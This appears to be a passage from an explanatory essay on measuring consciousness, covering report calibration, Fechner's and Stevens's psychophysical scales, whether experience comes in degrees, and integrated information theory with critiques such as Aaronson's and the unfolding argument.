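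This shows that the choice isn't arbitrary. But blindsight differs somewhat from the bowl of lukewarm water, where touch contradicted itself, so everyone could agree that touch was at fault. In blindsight, performance contradicts reports, and either could be wrong. Michel's second principle supports trusting the reports, while Phillips gives more weight to performance.

The four-point scale may have produced a better match for the bowl of water, a case in which reports contradict each other. GR reported no visual experience in part of her visual field, but her ratings on the scale suggested that she had weak experiences there. Both can't be true of the same stimulus, so at least one way of asking her must have given the wrong result. Researchers can discover this without access to her experience. They may also have some reason to prefer the scale, since someone with a very faint impression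 may find neither "yes" nor "no" accurate.

Michel replies to Schwitzgebel that researchers don't have to account for every source of error. If a volunteer sometimes presses the wrong button by accident, the errors will largely cancel out over two thousand trials. Researchers need to model only errors that consistently push the results in one direction, and Michel gives an example of researchers doing so.

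Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan asked volunteers to judge whether a briefly visible string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. As with the one- and two-dollar bets in Persaud's experiment, the volunteers might have bet low out of caution. In a simplified calculation, someone who cares equally about gains and losses should make the larger bet whenever she is more than 50% sure she is right. If losing a pound feels twice as bad as winning one feels good, she should make it only when she is more than 67% sure, because her probability of being right, *p*, must satisfy *p* > 2(1 − *p*).

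Fleming and Dolan modelled both kinds of person, varied the size of the bets, and found that their volunteers behaved like people who hate losing. They could also estimate how much each volunteer hated losing. Other researchers then developed versions of the test in which nobody could lose money.

The example answers the claim that introspective judgments are too complicated to model. However, the model describes how well a bet reflects a person's chance of *being right about the letters*, which researchers can check because they know what the letters were. They still have to assume that this kind of confidence goes with experience. By Michel's own 2019 distinction, Fleming and Dolan made the bets more accurate without showing that bets are a valid measure of consciousness.

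Michel also points out that a measure only needs to be accurate enough for its purpose. Scales that read two kilograms too high can still show that somebody has lost weight. Likewise, if magnetic stimulation lowers people's ratings and a sham treatment doesn't, an error that affects both groups equally doesn't change the comparison. But the experiment with fines shows why researchers can't assume that the error is equal in both groups. If a treatment makes people more cautious, their ratings will fall even if their experience stays the same.

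### Where the first guess leads

Michel claims only that calibration is possible and under way. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, doubts that calibration will necessarily lead everyone to the same result.

Mckilliam agrees that researchers can sometimes correct a report. People who say they have mental images differ in several ways from people who say they have none. For example, their pupils change size when they imagine things, and they have a stronger fear response to scary stories. If someone claimed to have vivid images but showed none of these effects, the best explanation might be that she was wrong about her own mind. Researchers would then be overruling her report using effects they had discovered by relying on other people's reports.

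But there may be more than one thing to discover. Mckilliam illustrates this with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess. To solve *x*² = 2, we replace each guess *x* with ½(*x* + 2/*x*). Starting at 1 gives 1.5, then about 1.417, and soon about 1.414. Starting at −1 gives −1.5, then about −1.417, and soon about −1.414. Both series become as precise as we like, but they approach different solutions.

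Research on consciousness might divide in the same way. Researchers who start by trusting reports may arrive at the brain processes that make information widely available or let us monitor ourselves, while those who start by trusting performance may arrive at the processes that handle perception. All of these processes exist, and both groups could learn to measure theirs very well without agreeing on which of them is experience. Different starting points didn't matter much in the end for temperature because there was a single phenomenon to find.

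The analogy shows only what could happen. Both sides in the blindsight dispute accept the same easy cases, such as the squirrel. Mckilliam suspects that researchers agree more about trusting reports than they seem to, but calls this speculative.

Mckilliam sees two obstacles to settling the matter by finding the best theory of consciousness and relying on it. First, even a successful theory might not answer the questions we need it for. In a garden snail, for example, some information travels widely through the nervous system, but we can't tell from global workspace theory whether that is enough for consciousness. Second, in the experiments most likely to separate two theories, it is often unclear whether the subject is conscious of anything. Researchers may then interpret the result using their favourite theory, and end up disagreeing more than before.

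A large experiment gives some support to this worry. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) describes how supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed beforehand on what would count against each theory. The researchers then tested 256 people with three kinds of brain recording. The results at least partly contradicted each theory's central prediction, and supporters of global workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Still, the experiment found problems for both theories, which we would not expect if supporters could explain away every result.

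### When a control removes too much

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to separate measures from theories. Suppose that people learn an association only when they are conscious of a stimulus. This would not show that consciousness made the learning possible, because people are usually conscious of stimuli that are easy to detect, and those stimuli might produce the learning even without consciousness. Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau therefore want researchers to control for "signal strength", which is how well a person can discriminate the stimulus. Researchers would do this by comparing stimuli that a person discriminates equally well but is conscious of to different degrees.

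Schwitzgebel worries that this control might remove part of consciousness itself. It would be absurd, for example, to test whether tall people are better at basketball by comparing only people with equally long bones. Michel and Lau reply that signal strength and consciousness can vary separately, as they seem to in blindsight, so they can't be the same thing.

But two things can vary separately even when one is a component of the other. Schwitzgebel notes that people are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night, though their bones stay the same length. If researchers held bone length fixed by comparing the same players in the morning and the evening, they would miss nearly all the effect of height.

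Signal strength may be a component of consciousness. If global workspace theory is right, being conscious of something consists in having the information available for many purposes, including discriminating the stimulus. Schwitzgebel concludes that using Michel and Lau's control to argue against that theory would be circular, because the control is valid only if the theory is false.

Supporters of the theory would be reasoning just as circularly if they left out the control because their theory says it isn't needed. Researchers can avoid taking sides by analysing their results with and without the control. If people still learn better from the stimuli they are conscious of when signal strength is equal, both sides have reason to think that consciousness helps. If the advantage disappears, one side will say that consciousness never mattered, and the other will say that the control removed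 its effect.

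## Does experience come in amounts?

Michel and Lau's control compares stimuli that a person is conscious of to different degrees, so it makes sense only if being conscious of something comes in degrees. Some features of experience clearly do vary in degree. A toothache can get worse overnight, and a trumpet sounds louder than a flute. But these comparisons only rank experiences, and we would need more than a ranking to measure them as physicists measure length.

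In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what we can find out about the things we give numbers to. Three of his types of scale matter most for experience.

| Scale | What we can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | Temperature in degrees Celsius |
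| Ratio | Also whether two ratios are equal | Length in metres |

The kind of scale we have depends on how far we could change its numbers without losing information. Diamond scores 10 on the Mohs hardness scale, but if it scored 1,000, the scale would rank the minerals just as well. With Celsius, we can change only the size of the degree and the position of zero. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Since 68 isn't twice 50, it means nothing to say that 20 degrees Celsius is "twice as hot" as 10, although equal differences in Celsius are still equal in Fahrenheit. With length, we can change only the unit. A plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches, and we can check this by laying two copies of the shorter plank end to end, which physically adds their lengths.

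The difference affects ordinary statistics. Suppose one volunteer rates two pictures 1 and 4 for visibility, and another rates them 2 and 3. Both average 2.5. If the researchers had called the top rating 10 instead of 4, the first volunteer's average would be 5.5, even though both volunteers saw the same things as before. Stevens thought most scales in psychology were only ordinal, and that averages on them were wrong to the extent that the steps were unequal. He didn't want to forbid them, because they often led to useful results.

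### Counting the steps

In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Gustav Theodor Fechner tried to measure sensations rather than just rank them on an ordinal scale. The psychologist Edwin Boring notes that Fechner first outlined the project in a book about heaven and the future life.

Fechner began with a regularity that he called Weber's law. The smallest increase that a person can notice is roughly a fixed fraction of what is already there. For weights, the fraction is about a fortieth, so someone who can just tell 400 grams from 410 will need a difference of about 20 grams at 800. Fechner's idea was to use each just noticeable difference as a unit of sensation and count the units. For a light, the reasoning goes like this:

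1. Let *b* be the weakest light that a woman can see at all. At this threshold, her sensation is zero.
2. Suppose she just notices an increase of 8%. After *n* such steps, the intensity of the light is *x* = *b* × 1.08ⁿ.
3. So the number of steps from the threshold to *x* is *n* = log(*x*/*b*) / log 1.08.
4. Assume that every step adds the same amount to her sensation. Then the sensation, *s*, is proportional to *n*, and *s* = *k* log(*x*/*b*), where *k* depends on the units.

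Fechner obtained the same result with calculus. For a tiny increase in the light, d*s* = *K* d*x*/*x*. Adding up these increases from *b* to *x* gives the logarithmic law, *s* = *K*(ln *x* − ln *b*).

Doubling the light takes log 2 / log 1.08 steps, or about nine. A light of 100 units rises to 108 at the first step and about 200 at the ninth, and nine more steps take it to about 400. A light ten times as strong as the first is only about thirty steps up, and one a thousand times as strong is about ninety. This fits the everyday observation that a candle makes a big difference in a dark room and hardly any in sunshine.

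Below the threshold, the formula gives negative numbers. A light half as strong as the weakest visible one comes out at minus nine steps. Fechner took negative values to represent unconscious sensations, but he admitted that the idea might not be obvious to everyone.

He also knew that Weber's law fails for very weak and very strong stimuli. He didn't think this mattered much, because experimenters can find and count the just noticeable differences even where they aren't a fixed fraction of the stimulus. The method would still work there, although the logarithm would be wrong.

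Mathematicians and psychologists have often accused Fechner of faulty reasoning. Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that his derivations are valid and that these critics misread him, partly because he explained himself badly. But even a valid derivation depends on its assumptions, and the fourth step assumes that the change from 100 to 108 *feels* as large as the change from 200 to 216. The experiments don't establish this, because they show only where the woman notices a change.

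### Equal or equally noticeable?

The philosopher Franz Brentano raised this objection when he visited Fechner in 1873. According to Seron's *The Fechner-Brentano Controversy on the Measurement of Sensation* (2011), Brentano accepted that just noticeable increases are equally noticeable but saw no reason to think that they are equal. For example, a centimetre added to a short pencil might be as easy to notice as twenty centimetres added to a long plank, but the two additions are not equal.

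Brentano proposed instead that each step increases the sensation by the same *proportion*. Then d*s*/*s* = *k* d*x*/*x*, so *s* = *c* × *x*ᵏ, where *c* is another constant. Suppose a light produces a sensation of 10 units and we double its intensity twice, which takes nine steps each time. If every step adds one unit, as Fechner thought, the sensation rises to 19 and then to 28. If every step adds 2%, it rises to about 12 and then to about 14. The woman presses the button at the same intensities in both cases, so we can't tell from her presses which law is right.

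Fechner replied that he found the distinction between equal and equally noticeable "incomprehensible". Yet he also insisted that a sheet of paper doesn't look brighter when we pay more attention to it. Brentano pointed out that this claim requires separating how strong a sensation is from how noticeable it is. Fechner later made a similar distinction himself in *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), where he wrote that two sensations can differ without anyone perceiving the difference, for instance when they belong to different people.

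### Does a loud sound contain quiet ones?

Brentano thought that Fechner might have been wrong about the sizes of the steps. The physiologist Johannes von Kries, in *Ueber die Messung intensiver Grössen und über das sogenannte psychophysische Gesetz* (1882), doubted that the steps had sizes at all. A minute contains sixty seconds, and we can compare lengths of time by counting their parts. A strong sensation doesn't contain weaker ones. The philosopher Hermann Cohen likewise argued that a sound doesn't seem to consist of two sounds half as loud.

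Von Kries thought that calling two changes in sensation equal, when they occur in different parts of the scale, meant nothing until somebody laid down a convention. In his example, the statement that all the liquid water on Earth weighs 100 kilograms is false, but we know what it would take for it to be true. He thought we don't know what it would take for one conversation to be ten times as boring as another. He concluded that Fechner and his critics weren't disagreeing about any fact when they argued over the logarithm.

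Von Kries still allowed that we could measure sensations once we had decided which differences to count as equal. He thought the same was true of physical intensities, which scientists reduce to counting and measurements of space and time. Population density, for example, is a number of people divided by an area.

The philosopher Alexius Meinong objected that the argument about parts would apply to every intensity, including the physical ones that von Kries considered measurable. For example, two cups of water at 40 degrees don't make a jug of water at 80, so a high temperature doesn't contain lower ones any more than a loud sound contains quiet ones. Early thermometer makers started from the convention that equal expansions of the fluid mark equal differences in temperature. Regnault's comparisons later gave people a reason to prefer the expansion of air to that of mercury. Von Kries's objection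 therefore doesn't rule out a scale of sensation, but it does mean that we need a similar reason to prefer one way of equating differences in sensation to another.

In 1887 Fechner argued that a scale of sensation needs only judgments that one difference looks as large as another, and that people can make such judgments. For example, an experimenter shows someone two grey surfaces and a brighter third one, then adjusts the third until the second looks exactly midway between the other two. The perceived difference between the first and third is then twice each of the smaller differences, because it consists of them.

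Fechner called the philosophers' counterarguments "mere writing in the sand". His favourite evidence came from astronomy. Astronomers had long sorted stars by eye into classes called magnitudes, and Fechner said they aimed for equal steps in how bright the stars looked, except in the first class, which held bright stars that differed widely. When people later measured the starlight with instruments, they found that its intensity changed by roughly the same *ratio* from each class to the next, as Weber's law would suggest. The astronomers couldn't have arranged this, since they had no such instruments.

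The stars are good evidence that people judge brightness in an orderly way, and that two different methods support the same pattern. They are weaker evidence that these judgments track equal differences in sensation. An astronomer might have only one sense of how far apart two stars look, and might pick the same stars whether he was trying for equal differences or equal ratios. If so, his choices would fit Brentano's law as well as Fechner's.

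### Nineteen experts and one scale of loudness

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists, mathematicians and psychologists to decide whether human sensation could be measured. According to Stevens, they argued for seven years, mostly about what "measurement" meant. In 1938 one member complained that his colleagues "came out by that same door as they went in", and the committee asked for another year.

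For their final report, in 1940, the nineteen members concentrated on one example, the sone scale of loudness, which Stevens had helped to create. Researchers build such a scale by asking listeners to judge the ratio between the loudness of two tones. A sound of two sones should seem twice as loud as a sound of one. The members still disagreed as much as before. One held that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to that of a stimulus is meaningless until somebody explains what it means to add sensations.

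Stevens answered that addition matters less than physicists suppose. With three suitable balances, he said, someone could make a complete set of standard weights without putting two of them in the same pan. He took measurement to be just the assignment of numbers to things according to a consistent rule. On that view, it is easy to answer whether people can measure sensation, and more interesting to ask what kind of scale they have. He considered the sone scale a ratio scale, within the limits of error.

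On this definition, even numbering football players counts as measurement. Stevens saw why people would object, and the metrologists' vocabulary still excludes such cases. His scale types are controversial too. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), complain that designers of statistical software rely on the types without answering criticisms that date back to their introduction. That dispute is mainly about which calculations to allow, and we can distinguish order, differences and ratios without settling it.

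Stevens's reply removes the demand for addition, but he still has to show that when listeners say "twice as loud", their sensations stand in a ratio of two to one. Researchers can test part of this. If a listener calls tone B twice as loud as tone A, and tone C twice as loud as B, she ought to call C four times as loud as A. If she regularly calls it three times as loud, her "twice" doesn't work like the number two. If she passes the test, her judgments have the structure of a ratio scale, but we still have to assume that they reflect her experience. That problem isn't specific to loudness, because every method that relies on reports needs the same assumption.

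A harder problem is that different methods disagree, whereas air thermometers agreed with one another. Fechner's method of counting equal steps leads to a logarithmic law, but Stevens later used ratio judgments to defend a power law like Brentano's. Von Kries would have said that they had adopted different conventions. Until there is a reason to prefer one convention, the safest conclusion is that experienced loudness and brightness have an order and people can compare many of the differences, but nobody has established how many times louder one sound seems than another.

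### More intense, richer or more conscious

Even a perfect scale of loudness wouldn't measure how conscious the listener was. A woman lying in a dark, silent room with a terrible toothache has an intense experience with very little in it. If a dentist numbs the tooth and she walks home through a crowded market, her experience becomes milder and much richer. It would be strange to conclude from either change that she had become more or less conscious.

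Michel's distinction between clarity and consciousness also applies to intensity. He quotes the philosopher David Rosenthal, who thinks a stronger experience is more conscious only if the person is more strongly aware of the perception, not if its content is merely more intense, as when a light looks brighter.

When doctors speak of "levels of consciousness", they usually mean a person's overall state. They might place coma at the bottom, then the vegetative and minimally conscious states, and ordinary wakefulness at the top. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argue against ranking people on a single scale like this in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). They point out that a sighted person may be conscious of more things than a blind person without being more conscious. They also think that being conscious means having a subjective point of view, which one creature can't have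 to a greater degree than another.

Their other argument is that states of consciousness differ in several ways at once, such as in what can enter a person's experience and in how freely the person can use it to reason and act. On the perturbational complexity index, for example, the volunteer who was dreaming scored within the range of the minimally conscious patients. A dreamer may experience a detailed scene but can't answer a doctor. A minimally conscious patient may follow a moving mirror with her eyes, though what she experiences could be very simple. If each exceeds the other in one respect, we can't say who is more conscious overall until we know how much each respect counts.

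Sometimes there is a good way to combine several dimensions. Boxes differ in length, width and height, but we have a reason to multiply these into a volume, which is how much sand a box will hold. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen haven't shown that no such rule exists for consciousness. Anyone who wants a single scale has to supply the rule, as supporters of integrated information theory try to do.

Sienicki and Sienicki add in *Tractatus de Conscientia* (2026) that a number for consciousness means little without a timescale. The complexity index covers the 300 milliseconds after a magnetic pulse, but a patient with a brain injury may be responsive in the morning and unresponsive by noon.

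### Can something be all-or-nothing and still have degrees?

Many philosophers think a point of view can't come in degrees. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a blog post, accepts that a person can be half awake or barely make out a shape in the mist. But it argues that being half awake is still definitely like something, so the person is simply conscious. On this view, each mental state either is or isn't an experience, and it makes no sense to call one "partly" an experience.

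The premise may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A car is either moving or at rest, yet moving cars have different speeds. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "conscious" can work in a similar way, and they call it a minimal-standard adjective. "Wet" is an example, since a towel with any water in it is wet to some extent, but one wet towel can be wetter than another. They also try to explain why some philosophers find "more conscious than" odd.

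Their argument shows that the phrase can make sense, but not what a more conscious creature would have more of. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee starts from the metaphor that being conscious means having the lights on inside, and notes that "consciousness" might mean the light or the room it illuminates. The light stands for whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, and the room for what it feels like to be that creature. People who say that humans are more conscious than mice may only mean that humans have a better furnished room. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen could agree with that, because they object to the idea that the light itself is brighter.

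In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Andrew Lee (2023) thinks that the main objections to the idea that consciousness comes in degrees fail, but that we can't settle the question by reflecting on the concept. The answer depends on which theory of consciousness is true. For instance, if being conscious consists in having information widely available in the brain, that information might be more widely available in one creature than in another. Lee argues that most current theories imply degrees. This is a reason to take degrees seriously, but not yet to believe in them, since the theories conflict and most of them must be wrong.

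### Detection without amounts

Even if Lee is wrong and consciousness has no degrees, researchers could still detect it. Pregnancy has no degrees either, but a test can detect it by checking whether the concentration of a hormone passes a certain level. The complexity index could work in the same way. The highest score among the awake volunteers was about one and a half times the lowest, but nobody thinks that the highest scorer was one and a half times as conscious. The score would measure the brain's response, and whether it passed the cut-off would be evidence of whether the person was conscious. That is enough for most experimenters, who, as Michel notes, only want to know whether someone was conscious of a stimulus.

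A fetus develops gradually, and our ancestors' nervous systems evolved gradually. In each case, either there was a first moment of experience, which seems surprisingly abrupt, or there was a period when neither "conscious" nor "not conscious" was correct. The problem remains even if experience comes in degrees, because we can still ask when the amount first rose above zero. If there are such borderline cases, even a perfect detector would have no correct answer for them, but it could still be right about a talking adult or a stone.

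Detecting experience is not enough to answer some practical questions. To find out whether a drug relieves pain, doctors need only an order, in which patients can say whether they feel better or worse. To compare a fall from 8 to 6 on a ten-point pain scale with a fall from 4 to 2, they need to know that the steps are equal. If a company advertises that its drug cuts pain in half, it relies on a ratio scale of pain, with all the difficulties that Fechner and Stevens had with light and sound.

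## How integrated information theory derives a number from axioms about experience

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed and has revised several times, assigns a number to how much consciousness a whole system has, whereas Fechner and Stevens tried to put numbers on single sensations. The scale has a true zero, and the theory's supporters intend it to apply to a person, a bat or an electronic circuit. The theory both takes experience as given and measures it, starting from the certainty that experience exists and ending with a quantity that anyone could, in principle, calculate.

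### From a bedroom to a list of requirements

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which presents the current version of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) begin with a "zeroth" axiom, that experience exists. They consider it irrefutable because doubting whether I have an experience is itself an experience. In their theory, we only infer that the physical world exists, because it explains the regularities in what we experience.

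They then look for properties that every conceivable experience must have. A sense of self fails the test, since we can conceive of an experience without one, and people seem to have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. The sense that time is passing fails for the same reason. Five properties pass, which Albantakis and colleagues illustrate with someone who wakes up and sees the white wall of her bedroom, her bed and her body. For each property they propose a *postulate*, a requirement that a physical system must meet to have experiences.

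| Axiom | In the bedroom | Postulate |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for her, not for somebody else. | The system must affect itself. |
| Information | It is this specific experience. | Its present state must pick out a specific cause and effect within the system. |
| Integration | She doesn't experience the left side of the room separately from the right. | It must do so as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not. |
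| Exclusion | It takes in the scene before her, no less, and not the wall behind her head. | It must have definite borders. |
| Composition | Her body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room. | Groups of its units must have causes and effects of their own, and these can overlap. |

Under the theory's postulate of existence, to exist physically is to have "cause–effect power", the ability to affect things and be affected by them.

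Albantakis and colleagues hold that these requirements are necessary for consciousness, because no experience could lack the five properties, and sufficient, because no other property is essential to experience. The argument for sufficiency is weaker, because even a complete list of what is essential to experience may lose something when translated into causes and effects. The zeroth axiom, for example, concerns experience, but its physical translation requires only that units affect one another, as the parts of a doorbell do.

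Integrated information theory treats its translation of the axioms into physical terms as a hypothesis. Albantakis and colleagues call it an "inference to a good explanation" and want it judged by how simple it is, how much it explains and whether its predictions succeed. They also propose that an experience is *identical* to a certain structure of causes and effects. The resulting number is therefore uncertain even if the axioms are certain.

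### Two units that copy each other

A simplified example shows what "integrated information" means. Two units, A and B, can each be 0 or 1, and at each time step they swap states. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely.

Someone who knows the present state of both units can predict the next state of both. That is worth two bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Someone who looks only at A can't predict A at all, since its next state depends on B. The same goes for B. If *I* is the information that the present state gives about the next one, then

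*I*(whole) − [*I*(A) + *I*(B)] = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits.

If each unit had copied itself instead, the two would be separate things. The whole would still give two bits, but each part would give one, so the difference would be zero.

A one-way chain, in which B copies A and A takes a random value at each tick, scores zero. The whole gives one bit and the parts give none, so subtraction alone would suggest some integration. But the theory also considers cuts that block influence in only one direction, and it scores a system by the cut that loses the least information. Blocking influence from B to A loses nothing, because there is none. In the copying pair, blocking either direction loses a bit, so the pair counts as integrated.

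The full calculation is much longer:

1. Researchers describe the system with a table that gives the probability of each next state after each present state.
2. For every set of units, they find the cause and the effect that its current state specifies most strongly.
3. They find the cut that makes the least difference to these. The difference it makes is the set's integrated information, *φ* (small phi).
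4. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest *φ* counts as conscious.
5. Within that set, they calculate a *φ* for each group of units that has a cause and effect of its own, and for each overlap between these causes and effects. The total is Φ (big phi), the amount of consciousness. The pattern they form is supposed to account for what the experience is like.

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. Even counting only cuts into two groups, a system of *n* units can be cut in 2ⁿ − 2 ways if each direction counts separately. For 300 units that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theory inspired a practical substitute, the perturbational complexity index. Its success with patients supports a link between consciousness and complex, integrated brain activity, which is a much weaker claim than the theory's claim that consciousness *is* Φ.

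### Are the axioms certain, and do they lead to Φ?

In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi presented the axioms of an earlier version of the theory as self-evident truths that, following Descartes, nobody can doubt. The philosopher Tim Bayne examined these axioms one by one in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018) and concluded that each either is not self-evident or rules out no rival theory.

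The axiom that consciousness exists may be self-evident, but nearly every theory of consciousness already accepts it. If the axiom also means that a person's experience depends only on what is inside her, it rules out some theories but is no longer self-evident, because some philosophers think that experience depends partly on a person's history and surroundings. Another axiom says that each experience is "the particular way it is", but this is true of everything, not just experiences. The composition axiom says that every experience has parts, but a very simple creature might have an experience with none. Tononi himself had allowed that a photodiode, a light sensor with two states, is not completely unconscious.

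Integration seems the most secure of the five axioms. Albantakis and colleagues argue that if we try to imagine an experience that isn't unified, we end up imagining two unified experiences. This makes the axiom hard to deny, but also less useful. If a man hears a musical tone while his foot hurts, the axiom implies that whatever counts as *one* experience is unified, but not that the tone and the pain belong to the same one. So we can't use it to determine whether his brain has to contain one integrated system or two.

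In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch defends the axioms. She suggests that they need to be self-evident only to someone examining her own experience, and that most people who reject them do so for other reasons. Studies of talking adults can lend the axioms some support, and the axioms in turn help researchers extend the theory to unresponsive patients or distant species, where common-sense signs of consciousness no longer help. Mørch thinks any theory that applies so widely needs a principle that experiments can't establish.

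Bayne answers that introspection tells him what his own experience is like, and perhaps what human experience must be like, but he doesn't see how it could reveal what *every* experience must be like, including an octopus's. This seems right, because the test for an axiom is whether we can conceive of an experience without it, and as Nagel's bat example reminds us, our imagination tells us little about other creatures.

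Colin Klein, another philosopher in the symposium, suggests that researchers could treat the theory's axioms as the definition of a model, then ask whether anything in the brain fits it. Mathematicians can similarly study the consequences of Euclid's axioms without claiming that real space obeys them. Researchers could no longer claim that the theory's axioms are certain, but the mathematics would still be worth doing.

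Someone who accepts the axioms and postulates can still doubt that they lead to this particular formula. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks why the definition of Φ kept changing if the postulates determine it. Albantakis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the latest version uses the only measure of information consistent with their postulates. This is an improvement, but it settles the formula only for people who translate the postulates into mathematics the same way they do.

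### An encoder and a grid

Aaronson's better-known objection concerns simple machines. In 2014, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* described a system that does nothing except transform a list of numbers. A small version might receive 2, 1 and 4, treat them as the polynomial 2 + *x* + 4*x*², and calculate its value when *x* is 1, 2 and 3, which gives 7, 20 and 41. If the first number changes from 2 to 3, the results become 8, 21 and 42. Every output depends on every input, which makes the method useful for protecting data. CDs and DVDs use a code of this kind.

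It also makes the system highly integrated. Aaronson used an older definition of Φ and kept only the remainder after dividing each result by a large prime number, *p*. For *n* numbers, a version of the system in which every output appears twice scores

Φ = (*n*/2) log₂ *p*,

which is half of all the information the system holds. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, it would score higher than any plausible estimate for a human brain. Aaronson argued that a physical circuit could achieve something similar even if each logic gate were connected to only a few others, provided that the connections were well spread out. On the theory, such a machine could be far more conscious than we are.

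Tononi accepted this and added an example of his own, a flat square grid of XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. By Aaronson's estimate, the Φ of a grid with *n* gates is about √*n*, so a million gates would score roughly 1,000. A single line of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is. (Love describes Aaronson's example as a power grid, but it was a mathematical encoder, and Tononi's grid consisted of logic gates.)

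Tononi pointed out that people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that some cases settle what we mean by a word. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would conclude that it was broken or that it measured something other than temperature. Likewise, he argued, we start from the judgment that people are conscious and DVD players aren't, so a theory that reverses this is about something other than consciousness.

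Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, questioned the comparison. We can feel the heat of many different things, but each of us has direct access to only one case of consciousness. If the only hot thing anybody could feel were an electric kettle, people might conclude that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug. Our confidence that a grid isn't conscious could be a mistake of this kind. McKenty's point weakens the appeal to common sense, but it gives us no reason to think that the grid is conscious.

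Tononi's positive evidence comes from the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. The theory attributes this to the small number of connections between the cerebellum's modules. Aaronson asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum did not have its own experiences, which it would be unable to report. If common opinion can settle that question, it should also be able to settle whether the grid is conscious.

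Another reader, Matt, answered that the theory needs only the fact that the cerebellum contributes nothing to *our* consciousness, and patients can tell us about that. This is a fair defence, but the evidence then bears only on which parts of a human brain matter to human experience, and leaves open whether Φ detects experience in a grid. Aaronson (2019) notes in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that nobody has an independent measure of consciousness against which to check such predictions.

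### Same behaviour, different score

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) turn this difficulty into a general argument in *The Unfolding Argument*. In a *recurrent* network, signals can loop back to earlier units. In a *feedforward* network, they only move onwards, so *φ* is zero and, according to the theory, the network is unconscious. But mathematicians have proved that either kind of network can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs as closely as we like.

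The copying pair is an easy case. Suppose it runs for three ticks. We can replace A and B with four pairs of units in a row, each passing its states crosswise to the next pair. The last pair ends up exactly as A and B would have done, but no signal ever returns to where it started. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Scientific evidence about consciousness rests on people's reports, or on other measurements that agree with them.
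2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that responds to every input in the same way, including with the same reports.
3. No experiment based on their responses can tell the two networks apart.
4. Researchers can't treat brain activity itself as the sign of consciousness, because its relation to consciousness is what they are trying to discover.
5. So if the feedforward network can be conscious, the theory is false. If supporters insist that it can't be, no experiment could ever support them.

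Conversely, engineers could raise a feedforward network's *φ* as high as they liked without changing its behavior, by inserting one of Aaronson's encoders followed by a decoder that reverses the encoding.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. Supporters of the theory would have to say that her experience of the rain had changed or disappeared.

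The fourth premise is open to doubt. Brain indices, like thermometers, can be useful beyond the cases researchers used to calibrate them. In *IIT an empirically testable solution to the mind body problem*, Ellia argues that the unfolding argument rests on too strict an idea of science and on a radical functionalism that is unfit for such clinical work.

But a measure calibrated on human brains can be trusted only for brains like ours. Doerig and colleagues accept that *φ* may be a good marker of consciousness in people. Human brains have to fit inside a skull, and recurrent networks generally need fewer neurons to do the same work, so our brains would have loops even if loops had nothing to do with experience. The argument therefore casts little doubt on the clinical use of such measures, but more on the claim that experience is identical to a certain causal structure.

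Supporters have also defended the theory's starting point. Like Searle, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, reject the assumption that science can explain only objective properties. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that this defence makes the theory's problems worse. They argue that if a feedforward copy of a person would describe the same experiences without having any, we can't trust reports of experience. But the axioms rest on such reports, so anyone who accepts the theory has to reject its axioms.

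This last step doesn't follow. A person's experience might cause her to write down the axioms even if a copy could write the same words without it, just as a blackbird produces its own song even though a loudspeaker can reproduce it perfectly. But researchers who rely on responses can't tell the two networks apart, just as someone who only hears the song can't tell whether it comes from the bird or the loudspeaker.

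The problem may extend well beyond this theory. Doerig and colleagues think global workspace theory avoids it, because that theory identifies consciousness with a function that either kind of network could perform. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel are less optimistic in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). Researchers test any theory by comparing its prediction about a subject's experience, usually based on her brain, with what they infer from her reports. If the prediction and the reports can vary independently, we can replace the subject with a system that gives the same reports but gets a different prediction, and the theory will be wrong about at least one of them. If the reports completely determine the prediction, it can never conflict with what researchers infer from them, so no result could count against the theory.

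In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), Hoel says that if this dilemma held for every theory and every system, including humans, it would support the view that consciousness is beyond the reach of empirical science. But he suggests that humans may escape the dilemma. Predictions and reports may depend on each other loosely enough to disagree sometimes, and a test requires only that they can disagree.

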